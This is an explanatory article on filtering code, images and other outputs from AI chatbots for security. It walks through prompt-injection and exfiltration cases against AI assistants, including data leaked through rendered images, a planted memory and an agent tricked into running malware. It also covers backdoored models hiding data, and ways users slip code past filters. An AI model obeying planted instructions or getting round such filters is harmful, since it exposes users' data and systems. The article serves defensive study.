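# Filtering code and removing images, audio and video from AI responses for security

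## How a chatbot's reply can do harm

Output filtering is the security practice of checking, altering or withholding what an AI model produces before anything else acts on it. It covers text, computer code, images, audio and video, each of which is called a modality. Developers also screen what goes into a model and train it to refuse bad requests. Output filtering is meant to catch the harmful output those measures miss before it reaches a person or another piece of software.

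A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far and adding it. Some models also produce images or audio. The output is a string of characters or a file, which does nothing on its own. When a model first outputs a command that erases a disk, the command is about as dangerous as it would be printed in a textbook.

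A chatbot's reply does harm through a consumer, meaning whatever receives the reply and acts on it. A browser may display the reply, an interpreter (a program that executes code) may run it, a second AI system may treat it as an order, and a person may copy it somewhere or believe it. The payload is the part of the reply that does the damage. The CyberWire's glossary entry *payload* gives the word's older sense, the part of a malicious program that performs the malicious action. In a chatbot's reply, the payload can be a program, a web address or a plain sentence. It is hard to tell whether a reply is dangerous without knowing where it is going, because the same text can have no effect in a plain-text viewer but cause harm in a browser.

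### One reply, from model to screen

A user might ask an assistant that can read their email, through a chat window, what has come in this week about the budget. The assistant's software searches the mailbox, picks out a dozen messages, and combines them with the user's question and the developer's instructions in one long prompt for the model. One of the messages is from a stranger, who has included a request for the assistant to put confidential figures from elsewhere in the mailbox in its answer, laid out in a particular way.

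If the model complies, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system follows instructions planted in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024), a catalogue of such attacks on commercial products, credits the name to the programmer Simon Willison, who introduced it in 2022.

A model can follow instructions in a stranger's email because it receives the email, the developer's instructions and the user's question as one run of tokens, and it only predicts the next token. David C explains this by comparison with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can guarantee that a value never runs as a command, but a model has no such division. David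 C concludes that developers may never fully fix this weakness and should focus on limiting what a model can do when it follows a stranger's instructions.

A chatbot's reply usually goes first to the assistant's own server. Software there checks whether the model has written an answer for the user or a call to a tool, which is a function outside the model such as a web search or a calendar. This is the first point where something in the reply can run. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a guidance page from a non-profit that publishes security advice, gives a simple example. If a developer passes the model's text straight into a shell, the program that carries out typed commands, anyone who influenced the text can run commands on the server. Databases are exposed in the same way. If a chat feature turns users' requests into database queries without checking the queries, a user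 can ask for one that deletes every table. An assistant with more powers can do more harm. Rehberger describes a web page whose text got Claude Computer Use, an agent that operates a whole desktop, to download and launch malware.

Data can also leak from the server. When a tool fetches a web page, whoever runs the site receives the page's address, including any private data written into it. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a demonstration of this against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while the agent had access to a Gmail inbox. The request went out from the provider's machines, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might have shown no trace of it. A filter that checked only the finished answer would have run after the data had been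 sent.

Suppose, though, that the model has called no tools and written only an answer. The server passes it to the chat window, perhaps through a filter. Chat models commonly write in Markdown, a light notation in which a few punctuation marks stand for headings, links and pictures. The chat window translates this into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser draws the result. Several things can now happen before the user has touched anything:

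- If the translation lets a script through, the browser runs it as though it belonged to the chat page. Web developers know this as cross-site scripting. Rehberger cites a case at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, in which such a flaw led to the takeover of a user's whole account.
- If the answer contains an image that lives on some other server, the browser requests it at once, and the request can carry data out, as happened in the attack on Microsoft's workplace assistant that Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse.
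- If the chat runs inside a program such as Slack, Discord or Teams, the program may contact any linked site to build a preview of it, with the same result.

A reply can also do harm when the user acts on it. A link that leaks nothing when displayed can leak data when the user clicks it. In a demonstration that Rehberger reported to Google, instructions hidden in a document made the writing assistant in Google Docs produce a scam message with a phone number to call. The last step of that attack needs no software vulnerability, because the user makes the call. Similarly, a user who copies a command from the chat into a terminal runs by hand what a careless server would run automatically.

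A reply can also have effects beyond the chat screen. Some assistants save notes to a long-term memory and add them to later prompts. Rehberger found that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that quietly sent out the user's conversations in session after session. Programmers often use an assistant in a terminal, where certain invisible character sequences can control the display or put text on the clipboard. If the user forwards the answer to a colleague whose assistant reads incoming mail, the reply becomes part of that assistant's prompt.

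### Who is behind a harmful reply

In this example, an outsider plants the instructions. The user is the victim and would gladly cooperate with any defence. The chatbot's answer appears on the user's screen, not the outsider's, so the outsider can steal data only if there is some route for sending it out. Much of the defence against outsiders consists of finding and blocking those routes.

A different risk comes from a user who wants a harmful program or file. The assistant may work exactly as its developer designed it, display the code safely and leak nothing, yet still give this user malware to use against someone else. The user can also try to get around the filter by rephrasing the request, asking for the program in pieces, or repairing whatever the filter has damaged. A defence that assumes a cooperative reader will often fail against such a person, even if it works well against an outside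 attacker.

The model itself may also be compromised. Someone who can slip material into its training data may be able to install a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to OWASP's list of AI risks, explains that backdoors are hard to catch because the system works normally, and passes routine tests, until it receives the trigger. Screening the user's incoming mail for suspicious instructions does little to prevent this, since the trigger can be an ordinary-looking phrase. A compromised model also writes every word of its replies, so it has more room than an outsider for steganography, which means hiding data inside an innocent-looking image, recording or text.

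These can overlap, as when an outsider emails the trigger for a backdoor that somebody else installed. Some harm begins without an adversary. OWASP gives the example of a model that recommends a software package that does not exist; a developer who searches for the name may download something infected. A check on the output examines the reply itself, so it does not need to determine how the reply became harmful.

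### How OWASP classes the problem

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) calls the problem improper output handling, meaning a failure to check and clean a model's output before passing it to another component. OWASP lists it among the ten main risks for applications that use language models. The current edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August 2026, replaces the 2025 numbering.

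In Respan's summary of the new edition, improper output handling means unsafe use of output. Output that is merely wrong falls under misinformation, and checking what goes into the model falls under prompt injection. In the email example, the stranger's message is a prompt injection, and letting the chat window run a script is improper output handling. Fixing either flaw would stop that attack, but only the second has a known, reliable fix.

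The 2026 edition also widened the entry. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's reading of the document, lists as additions terminals that act on invisible control sequences and chat windows that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a reply. Respan adds insecure code that programming assistants write. The entry ranked second in 2023, under the name "insecure output handling", fifth in 2025 and tenth in 2026. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec project, told ReversingLabs, another security company, that the entries above it had become more urgent but that output handling had not become safe.

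The ranking mostly reflects opinion. ReversingLabs reports that a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of it and past incidents for one quarter. The project gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, although the voters put it first. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clear cases reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare.

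MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for improper validation of generative AI output, *CWE-1426*, but MITRE directs analysts to look first for an older and better-known fault, such as a program that runs text it should have treated as data. This seems right for much of the problem, because web developers were dealing with hostile text in browsers and databases long before chatbots, and many of their fixes carry over unchanged.

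OWASP's category applies less well to a user who asks for malware, because it concerns components that mishandle a reply, and in that case no component does. The category and OWASP's advice both closely fit an attack by an outsider. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP wants developers to assume an injection will eventually succeed, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

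Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objected in the ReversingLabs article that the industry will hear this as a call for more gates and approval steps, and that nobody can inspect their way to a secure agent, because an agent's behaviour is new on every run. This objection is stronger against approving an agent once, in advance, than against filtering each reply as it appears. There is still reason to take it seriously for filters, because according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, attacks like Shadowleak involve receiving mail, reading documents, visiting a public page and returning an answer, each of which can look legitimate in isolation.

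### Four ways to respond

A developer can use a rule or a trained classifier to detect unwanted content in a reply, then suppress it by withholding the reply or deleting part of it. The email assistant, for example, might delete every web address that leads outside the company. This method leaves ordinary answers unchanged, but it works only if the detector recognises the bad ones. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases in a model's input, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Output meant for a machine is somewhat easier to detect, since a browser will load an image only if the reply follows a notation the chat window understands, whereas a scam in plain English needs no special notation.

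Another option is to leave the content in place and make it harmless. Escaping alters special characters so that the program receiving the reply displays code as text instead of running it. The method has to match the destination, because text that is safe in a browser can still do damage in a terminal. OWASP recommends one encoding for web pages and another for databases. Sanitisation is the equivalent for media files. It rebuilds or alters a file to destroy hidden content while preserving the picture or sound.

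Other measures in this group restrict the environment in which the reply is run or displayed. A sandbox is a closed environment in which code runs without access to the rest of the system or the network, though NIST's *Sandbox*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, allows access to expressly authorised resources. An allowlist is a list of permitted addresses, formats or values, with everything else refused. With an allowlist, the email assistant could show images only from the employer's own server, and its developer would not need to know any attacker's address beforehand. Escaping and sandboxes protect the user and the company, but they do not stop a user who wants malware from reading the escaped program on the screen, copying it and running it on another machine.

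Conversion to a safer form is more relevant for that user. The main example is pseudocode, a structured description of a program that is written for people and that no standard interpreter will run. Someone who asks the email assistant for a script to sort the mailbox would get a description of the steps instead. This keeps much of what a learner needs but removes the code that could be run immediately. It gives less protection if the reader or another model can easily turn the description back into a program.

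Modality removal disables an entire type of output regardless of its content, so it doesn't rely on a detector that could make mistakes. Rehberger reports that Amazon fixed a leak in Q for Business, its workplace assistant, by no longer rendering any links. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT applies the idea more broadly. Every user loses that output, including the great majority whose replies contained nothing harmful. For example, an email assistant that blocks all images to stop them from leaking the mailbox also can't show a budget chart sent by a colleague.

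## Executable code: what counts and how it is found

Before a developer can filter code out of a chatbot's replies, someone has to decide what counts as code. Appearance is a poor guide because the same text can be an ordinary phrase or a working command, depending on where it is sent. The words "delete from customers" could be a note on a marketing team's to-do list, but they are also a complete command in SQL, the language that most business databases accept, and running it empties the table of customers.

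Executable text is best defined relative to its consumer. Text is executable for a consumer that will carry out instructions written in it, and inert for one that only stores or displays it. A developer therefore cannot determine whether a reply contains code without first listing the consumers it can reach, including those it reaches when a user copies or forwards it.

### Testing the definition

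The SQL command shows why a filter cannot rely on punctuation to detect code. Many programming languages use a lot of brackets and semicolons, but SQL uses English words in roughly English order, so a short command may look like an item on a to-do list. The definition still covers the command because it would run if sent over a database connection, even though it does nothing in the chat window.

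A spreadsheet formula is similar, except that the consumer is easier to overlook. Spreadsheet programs calculate any cell that begins with an equals sign, and some of their functions fetch data from a web address. The same characters do nothing in an email. A developer who lets an assistant offer its answer as a downloadable table has added a consumer, perhaps without noticing, because the file looks like plain text in an editor but a spreadsheet program will calculate any formulas in it.

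SVG, a picture format, stores an image as text that describes its shapes, and the text may include a script. A browser that opens the file as a page of its own will run the script, while a browser that shows the file as a picture inside another page will not. One program can therefore be two consumers, depending on how it receives the file. (Scripts in media files get a section of their own later.)

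Configuration files are harder to classify. They often contain settings but no commands, yet a setting may determine which program a build tool starts, and changing one line can turn off a security check. Under the definition, such a file is executable for the tool that reads it. That seems right, but almost any structured data affects what some program does, so applying the definition strictly would classify nearly all of it as code. A reasonable limit is to count only settings that name a command, an address or a permission.

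Terminal control characters are invisible, so a person checking the reply on screen will find nothing wrong. They are among the easiest cases for software to handle because they form a small, known set that ordinary answers hardly ever need, so a program can strip them without judging what they were for.

An AI agent that acts on plain English is also a consumer, and any sentence it reads could be executable. The later section on pseudocode addresses this problem.

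### The LangChain flaw of 2023

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models. Its LLMMathChain component answered arithmetic questions by having the model turn each question into a line of Python, which the component ran to get the answer. *CVE-2023-29374*, a summary of the flaw by the security company Wiz, explains that the component ran the line with `exec`, a Python function that executes any code it receives. Anyone who could get the model to write something other than arithmetic could run their own program on the machine that hosted the application.

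MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, dates from 5 April 2023 and covers a flaw in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) classes it as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that a downstream component will use. This classification matches the consumer-relative definition, since the text became dangerous when one component passed it to another.

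A code detector would have been useless here because the component needed the model to write Python. Even "2 + 2" is a valid Python program, so a filter that banned code would also have banned the sums. It is better to restrict the component that evaluates the model's output. Whatever the model writes, an evaluator that accepts only numbers, brackets and arithmetic operators can't run anything except arithmetic.

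### Keeping code visible but inert

Developers can often change how the consumer behaves, in which case they may not need to find the code at all. *Trusting AI Output?*, a guide for web developers from the identity-management company Auth0, covers three consumers.

The browser example is a chatbot that summarises web pages. A hostile page contains instructions to put a script in the summary, and the model includes it. The application then inserts the summary into its own page through the `innerHTML` property, which tells the browser to interpret the text as web-page code. Replacing `innerHTML` with `textContent` stops the attack because the browser then treats the reply as plain text, in effect escaping it.

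For the database, the fix is a parameterised query, which the developer writes in advance with a gap for a value. In Auth0's example, a shop lets staff search for products by category. The model returns a small structured record, not SQL, that names an action and a category, and the application puts the category in the gap. The database receives the query and the value separately, so if the model supplies "Toys" followed by a command to delete a table, the database treats the whole text as a category name and finds no match.

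Shell commands have no equally tidy separation, so Auth0 recommends not letting the model write them. Instead, the application offers a few fixed functions, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The model supplies only the folder's name, and the function checks that the folder is inside a permitted area.

Where these fixes apply, suppressing code adds little security and makes the response less useful. A programmer who asks why a web page isn't working needs to see the faulty script, and a chat window that escapes it properly can show it safely. The same is true of a query shown in a tutorial.

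These fixes have limits. A parameterised query works only if the developer can foresee the questions. If an analyst wants to ask a sales database any question at all, the model has to write the SQL itself, so the whole reply is a command and there is no harmless value to separate out. Auth0 advises never running such SQL, but many products exist to run it. For them, a database account that can read data but not change it is probably a better safeguard than a filter. Escaping does not protect a user who copies the text into a terminal. Some developers also want no code in replies for reasons unrelated to their own software. A bank, for example, may not want its help desk to write programs for strangers. Both of these cases require a way to detect code in the reply.

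### Marked blocks, rules and parsers

The method that takes the least computation is to search for marks that the model itself wrote. In Markdown, a line of three backticks, called a fence, opens a code block, and another closes it. A filter can find the fences and either delete the text between them or pass it to a stricter check.

This depends on the model using fences consistently. *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven open models on 3,820 program-translation tasks. Depending on the model, 26.4% to 73.7% of the outputs needed cleaning up before they could be compiled, often because they mixed code with explanation. Some outputs had no fences, and some had a closing fence but no opening one. Asking for a fixed format in the prompt and extracting the code with a search pattern succeeded in 92.73% of cases on average. *APILOT* (2024),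 which describes a system for steering models away from outdated functions, reports extraction rates of 98.56% to 100% with a similar format instruction.

*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measures a subtler problem in newer models. A model that writes a whole Markdown document may wrap its answer in a fence and then use fences of the same length for the examples inside. Under the common Markdown standard, the first bare fence inside closes the outer block. Lee and Kang gave 16 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, 248 requests from real conversation logs, all for documents likely to contain code. The boundaries broke in 1.97% of the replies, and in 17.5% of those where the model had wrapped the whole answer without being told to. In one case, a user asked for a slide presentation about computer arithmetic, and the extraction software recovered only lines 2 to 22 of the 95 lines Claude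 Opus 4.5 wrote.

A filter that relied on the same software would have inspected those 21 lines and treated the rest as prose. The rate is low, and it is probably lower in ordinary chat, since Lee and Kang chose requests likely to produce code fences. But nobody in the study was trying to evade a filter, and a user who wants to get code past this one can ask the model to leave the fences out.

Pattern rules can find code that is not marked off by code fences. Malware analysts have long written them for YARA, a tool that searches files for specified patterns. A YARA rule generally contains strings to look for and a condition that sets which of them must appear. A rule for Python might look for a line that imports a networking library. Such rules run quickly, and a security team can read one and see exactly what will trigger it.

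They are also very literal. A guide to NVIDIA's filtering toolkit hosted by Mintlify gives a sample SQL rule that matches "select" followed later in the line by "from", in upper or lower case. "Select a date from the calendar" would trigger the rule. They can miss real code just as easily. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, tested `file`, the standard Unix program for identifying files, on a line of JavaScript with spaces around its equals sign. The program labelled the line plain text, but recognised it as JavaScript when the spaces, which make no difference to a browser, were removed.

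Another approach is to run the text through a parser, the part of a programming language's software that checks grammar and works out a program's structure. Text that parses as Python may be Python. Parsers accept most genuine code. In *APILOT*, between 95.5% and 99.8% of the code extracted from seven models' replies parsed. But parsers also accept a lot of text that isn't code. The phrase "this is not that" is a grammatical Python expression, and a shell will read almost any line of ordinary words as a command followed by its arguments. Parsers also reject programs with errors that a reader could repair in seconds, such as a missing bracket.

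Models produce such near-misses regularly in some situations. When Lee and Kang asked for Python functions whose documentation contained the triple quotation marks that also enclose it, none of the code from one recent model, Qwen3.6-27B, parsed, and only 26.7% of the code from another, GLM-4.7, did. A parser is a good test of whether an interpreter will run code as it stands, but not of whether a person has received a usable program.

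### Trained classifiers

Classifiers trained on examples avoid some of this brittleness because they weigh many weak signs together. They can also be very small. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), written for a competition on recognising machine-written code, describes one that sorts lines into code and text using sequences of three to five characters. A sequence counts for more if it is common in the line and rare elsewhere. The training examples were code from the programming forum Stack Overflow and chat messages from Twitch, a video-streaming site. Twitch chat is very different from a legal assistant's prose or a recipe, so the classifier might do worse on those.

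Many real lines contain both code and prose. *Natural Language or Not (NLoN)* (2018), which presents an earlier line-by-line classifier, counts every mixed line as prose for simplicity. This suits its purpose of cleaning up text for software-engineering research, but it is close to the worst choice for a security filter, because a dangerous command would most naturally reach a user on a mixed line, such as "to fix this, paste the following into your terminal" followed by the command.

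Other classifiers also name the language. Classifying whole files was nearly solved years ago: *Machine Learning Based Source Code Classification Using Syntax Oriented Features* (2017) reports 99.0% accuracy across 29 languages. Snippets are much harder. *SCC* (Alreshedy, Dharmaretnam and colleagues, 2018) reached 75% on Stack Overflow snippets in 21 languages, against 55.5% for a commercial tool. *Predicting the Programming Language of Questions and Snippets of StackOverflow* (2018) found that accuracy rose as the minimum snippet length went from 10 to 100 characters, and that adding the text of the surrounding question improved it by 14%. A current language model would surely do better than these old classifiers, but some short snippets are valid in several languages, so no classifier can identify the intended language from the snippet alone.

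The most developed tool of this kind is Google's Magika, which identifies file types, including programming languages. Gmail uses it to decide which attachments need which malware scanner. The 2024 version takes 512 bytes (roughly 512 characters of English) from the start, middle and end of a file and passes them to a small neural network. Fratantonio and colleagues tested it on 1.2 million files of 113 types and measured an average F1 score of 99%. The F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of the tool's labels that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the items of a type that it finds:

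F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

`file` scored 1% on PowerShell, the Windows command language, and Magika scored 99%. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) says the tool now covers more than 200 file types and is more accurate on code and configuration files. *Magika*, the project's current page, reports a time of about 5 milliseconds per file.

Magika is less suited to filtering replies than it appears, because a reply is not much like a file. In the 2024 test, it scored 84% on plain text and 92% on Markdown, and most chatbot replies are one or the other. The plain-text category included random strings of characters, which may have lowered its score. Accuracy also fell on inputs under about 100 bytes, because the tool falls back on a generic label such as "text" when its confidence is low. Many destructive commands are that short. Hex's *Magika*, the documentation for a version in the Elixir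 language, adds that very small inputs get a generic label without going through the neural network.

Long replies cause a different problem. If a 6,000-character answer contains one command about a quarter of the way through, the 2024 design's three samples miss it. Fratantonio and colleagues also did not test files that mix several types, and they acknowledge that someone might be able to deliberately fool the network. A developer can split the reply into pieces before classifying it, which solves the mixing problem but produces short inputs, on which these tools are least reliable. I don't think anyone has published a measurement of how well the combination works on chatbot replies.

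When code is rare, even a filter with a good score can raise many false alarms. Its usefulness depends on both its recall and its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Suppose one reply in a hundred contains code, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Out of 10,000 replies, it catches 99 of the 100 that contain code but also flags 99 of the 9,900 that do not, so half of its alarms are false. The Magika test used roughly equal numbers of every type, and Fratantonio and colleagues note that its scores do not carry over directly to settings with a different mix.

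### LLM Guard

The security company Protect AI offers ready-made detectors in an open-source toolkit called LLM Guard. One of them, BanCode, can check prompts or replies. In prompts, it might stop employees from pasting in their company's private code. In replies, it aims to catch malicious snippets before they run, according to Protect AI's *Ban Code Scanner*. BanCode flags all code and does not try to tell malicious code from ordinary code, a problem the next section covers.

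A small language model with 28.8 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, finds the code. Its developer, vishnun, reports in *codenlbert-sm* that it was 99.8% accurate on validation examples from the dataset used to build it. That figure is weak evidence of how accurate the model is on replies that mix code with explanation. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of prose lines, and the errors were independent, a filter that checked 50 lines of prose one at a time would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.998⁵⁰).

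BanCode is fast enough for most chat applications. Protect AI measured an average delay of 21.71 milliseconds for a 248-character prompt on an ordinary cloud server, or 17.54 milliseconds with ONNX, software that speeds up trained models. The documentation lists the benchmark for replies as a work in progress. The delay should be similar for a reply of the same length, but replies are usually much longer.

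The toolkit's other detector, called Code, lets a developer permit or forbid particular languages. Protect AI's *Code Scanner* lists 26, from Python to COBOL. According to the same page, the scanner reads only code snippets in Markdown, so it has all the weaknesses of fences and misses code that the model writes without them. The list includes PowerShell but omits SQL and the Unix shell languages, so a developer can't rely on the scanner to detect database queries or Linux shell commands.

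### NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, detects code with YARA rules instead of a trained model. *Agentic Security*, part of NVIDIA's documentation, matches each set of rules to where a reply will be used, so the developer needs to know where the reply is going but does not have to decide whether it is code in general. The Python rules are for replies that go to a code interpreter, and the SQL rules are for replies that become part of a database query. The cross-site scripting rules are for replies that an application displays as HTML or Markdown. Another set covers Jinja, a template system that can also evaluate expressions.

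When a rule matches, the toolkit can "reject" the reply, replacing all of it with a refusal, or "omit" only the matching text. NVIDIA's *nemo_microservices.types.shared.injection_detection*, a reference page for programmers, ranks reject as the safest option, followed by omit and then "sanitize", which NVIDIA has not yet built.

Rejecting a response is safer than deleting the matched text, because a rule matches a sign of code, which may not be the harmful part. If the rule looks for the line that loads a networking library, deleting that line leaves the rest of the program intact, and the user can put the line back. Deletion can also join the text on either side into something new that no rule has checked. Mintlify's guide warns that omitting code may not fully work and could still lead to malicious activity. Rejection passes none of the response on, but it tells the user which rule matched,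 which helps both honest developers and people probing the filter.

In a demonstration in its documentation, NVIDIA asks Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to write a Python script that fetches the weather in Santa Clara over the internet. NVIDIA calls this a "possibly unsafe request." The example output is a complete working script, so the Python rule might seem to have missed it.

More likely, nothing checked it. Earlier on the same page, NVIDIA explains that a developer must choose the rules and the action and must also add injection detection to the list of output checks. The demonstration's configuration file sets the rules and the action but does not add injection detection to that list. NVIDIA's separate tutorial, *Configuring Injection Detection*, turns the output check on, and the same request to the same model produces a refusal that names the rule `import_networking`. NVIDIA's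 *Detecting Injection Attacks with Guardrails* sends a nearly identical request to a smaller Llama model, and the toolkit blocks that reply too.

The rule does find networking code, but the script it blocked was harmless. Refusing all networking code may be sensible for an agent that sends every reply to an interpreter, but it would frustrate users of a programming tutor. Mintlify's guide lists legitimate code examples and technical documentation among the unsuitable uses. The demonstration also shows how easily a filter can be listed in a configuration file without running, since the application carried on normally without it. Developers can catch this with a rule that matches a harmless word. NVIDIA's tutorial includes one that rejects any reply containing "Ethernet", so a developer who asks about Ethernet and gets an answer knows that the check is off.

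### When the user sees the text before the detector does

Everything so far assumes that the detector has the finished reply. But most chatbots stream their replies, displaying each piece as the model generates it, because people dislike waiting. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes two options for the server. It can hold the reply back until the check is complete, or it can display text before the decision and accept an "exposure window" in which unsafe content may already be on screen.

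Deleting the text afterwards can protect a cooperative user, who has probably not run a half-finished script before it disappears. It does not stop a user who wants the script from saving it as it arrives, and it cannot undo whatever a browser may already have done with a finished line. Streaming has no benefit when the output goes to a database or a shell, because the application has to wait for the complete command anyway and can check it whole.

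The usual compromise is to check the response in chunks. NVIDIA's sample configuration leaves streaming off, but its default streaming settings use 200-token chunks and recheck the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that a suspicious phrase split across the boundary stays whole. A rule that requires two strings can still miss a match if they are more than 50 tokens apart. Another setting, `stream_first`, is on by default and sends each chunk to the user before it is checked. A developer who turns on streaming and keeps the defaults therefore lets users see unchecked text, perhaps unknowingly.

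*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds the text back for less time. The system collects tokens in a buffer until a sentence ends. It then checks the reply so far while the model writes the next sentence, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. After a short wait at the start, the display runs about one sentence behind the model. In tests on five collections of safe and unsafe replies, the system caught 90.5% of the unsafe ones within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of the safe ones.

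Judging an unfinished reply is harder than judging a finished one. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that without the rest of the reply, detectors can block sensitive but harmless text or fail to stop attacks. Repeated checks also give a detector more chances to be wrong. On one of the datasets Yu and colleagues used, LlamaGuard 3, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, flagged 59.41% of the safe replies at some point before they ended.

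These tests concerned harmful content in general, not code, and sentences are a poor unit for checking code. A full stop in a program usually separates two names, and a script may run for 60 lines without anything that resembles a sentence ending. The natural unit is the fenced block. A server can release prose as it comes, stop at an opening fence, and wait for the closing one before checking and showing the block. The user then gets the whole script at once after a pause, which seems a minor drawback.

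If the policy bans all code, the server can act as soon as the opening fence arrives, before it receives any of the code. When code has no fence, the detector has to recognise it from its first line or two, and published accuracy figures are worst for short snippets.

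## Malicious code: telling it from ordinary code

A programming assistant that withholds all code is useless, so its developer needs a filter that blocks only harmful programs. The filter has to judge what a program would do and whether that would be harmful, which is much harder than recognising code.

### Present, insecure or malicious

Code is present in a reply if some consumer could run it. It is insecure if whoever wrote it meant no harm but made a mistake that somebody could exploit. It is malicious if its purpose is to harm someone.

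Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, the documentation for a set of open-source filters, lists insecure code and malicious code as separate risks. In its example of insecure code, a developer asks a coding agent for a way to filter users by email domain. The agent copies a popular snippet from the web that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. Nobody planted the snippet, but a visitor could now run a database command by typing it where the page expects a domain.

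A program can be malicious without being insecure. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, may contain no exploitable mistake. Malicious code can also be impossible to tell from an honest mistake. If an attacker used prompt injection to get the same faulty query into a company's software, the query would be malicious, but its text would be identical to the one written by accident.

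Ransomware can also perform the same steps as an ordinary backup script, which might go through a folder, encrypt every file, delete the unencrypted copies and store the key on another machine. The two differ in who owns the files and who will hold the key, and neither fact is in the program. A ransom note would reveal the program's purpose, but the encryption works without one. Many other programs are ambiguous in this way. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, mentions software that replaces the advertisements in web pages, which may be malware, an ad blocker, or a trade-off that the user knowingly accepted.

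The same script can be a good answer for one user and a dangerous one for another. A filter that also reads the request has more information, but a user who wants ransomware can say the script is for backups.

### Static analysis: CodeShield

Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. Companies already use it to check code that people write, and Meta adapted it in a tool called CodeShield to check code that models write. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents CodeShield, which is meant to prevent "insecure or dangerous code", as one of three main filters for AI agents.

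Meta's *CodeShield* describes rules for eight programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness. Some rules are plain text patterns, while others use Semgrep, an analyser that takes a language's grammar into account. A first pass settles about 90% of inputs, typically within 70 milliseconds. Suspicious inputs go to a fuller analysis, which can bring the total above 300 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a coding agent to revise its program and resubmit it until it passes.

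The accuracy figures come from *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), which introduced the underlying detector to measure how often models write insecure code. The paper tested the detector on 50 model-written samples per language, labelled by hand as secure or insecure. The detector had 96% precision and 79% recall, so nearly all the code it flagged was insecure, but it missed about one insecure sample in five. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) repeats both figures and warns that the tool is "not a panacea".

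These figures measure how well the detector finds mistakes, and it does worse at finding malicious code. *STELP* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a test on programming solutions injected with malicious code. CodeShield blocked 68% of the malicious samples and 7% of the harmless ones. A developer of a competing tool has a reason to choose an unflattering test, but the result is not surprising, because CodeShield's rules were written to find careless programming.

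Meta combines CodeShield with two other tools to defend against malicious code planted through prompt injection. PromptGuard looks for manipulative instructions in incoming text, and AlignmentCheck examines an agent's reasoning for signs that it has abandoned the user's goal. Both look outside the code for evidence of its purpose. They help less when the user wants malware, because an agent that writes it is still pursuing the user's goal.

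Even for accidental flaws, the 79% recall figure may be too high. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, on working Python programs from three open models. It did not test CodeShield, which uses some of the same technology. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks with its own security tests, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs were insecure, depending on the model. The analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs.

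Recall was far higher, 80.0% to 93.8%, on a benchmark called RiskyPy. But RiskyPy includes only tasks on which an analyser had flagged a model's solution, and the tools flagged at least three quarters of all working programs there, safe or not. Results depend heavily on the choice of test, which is probably why these figures and Meta's are so far apart. Many of the SecEvalPlus weaknesses, such as a missing permission check, leave no pattern in the code for a rule to match.

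A rule that doesn't account for a program's purpose can flag code the program needs. In BaxBench, a third benchmark, web applications must accept connections from any network address so that the tests can reach them, but one Semgrep rule flags this setting. When Lunghi and colleagues passed these alerts back to the models during writing, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first, which made the applications unreachable. Among working applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 38.6% of those flagged were exploitable, compared with 41.0% overall, so the alerts did not help identify exploitable applications.

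Part of the difficulty is that even experienced engineers can disagree about which programs are insecure. Two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, independently judged 50 of the RiskyPy programs and agreed on only 33. Most of the disagreements arose because one was stricter than the other. When experts disagree, a filter's score depends partly on whose judgments it was tested against.

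### Guard models: SingGuard-NSFA

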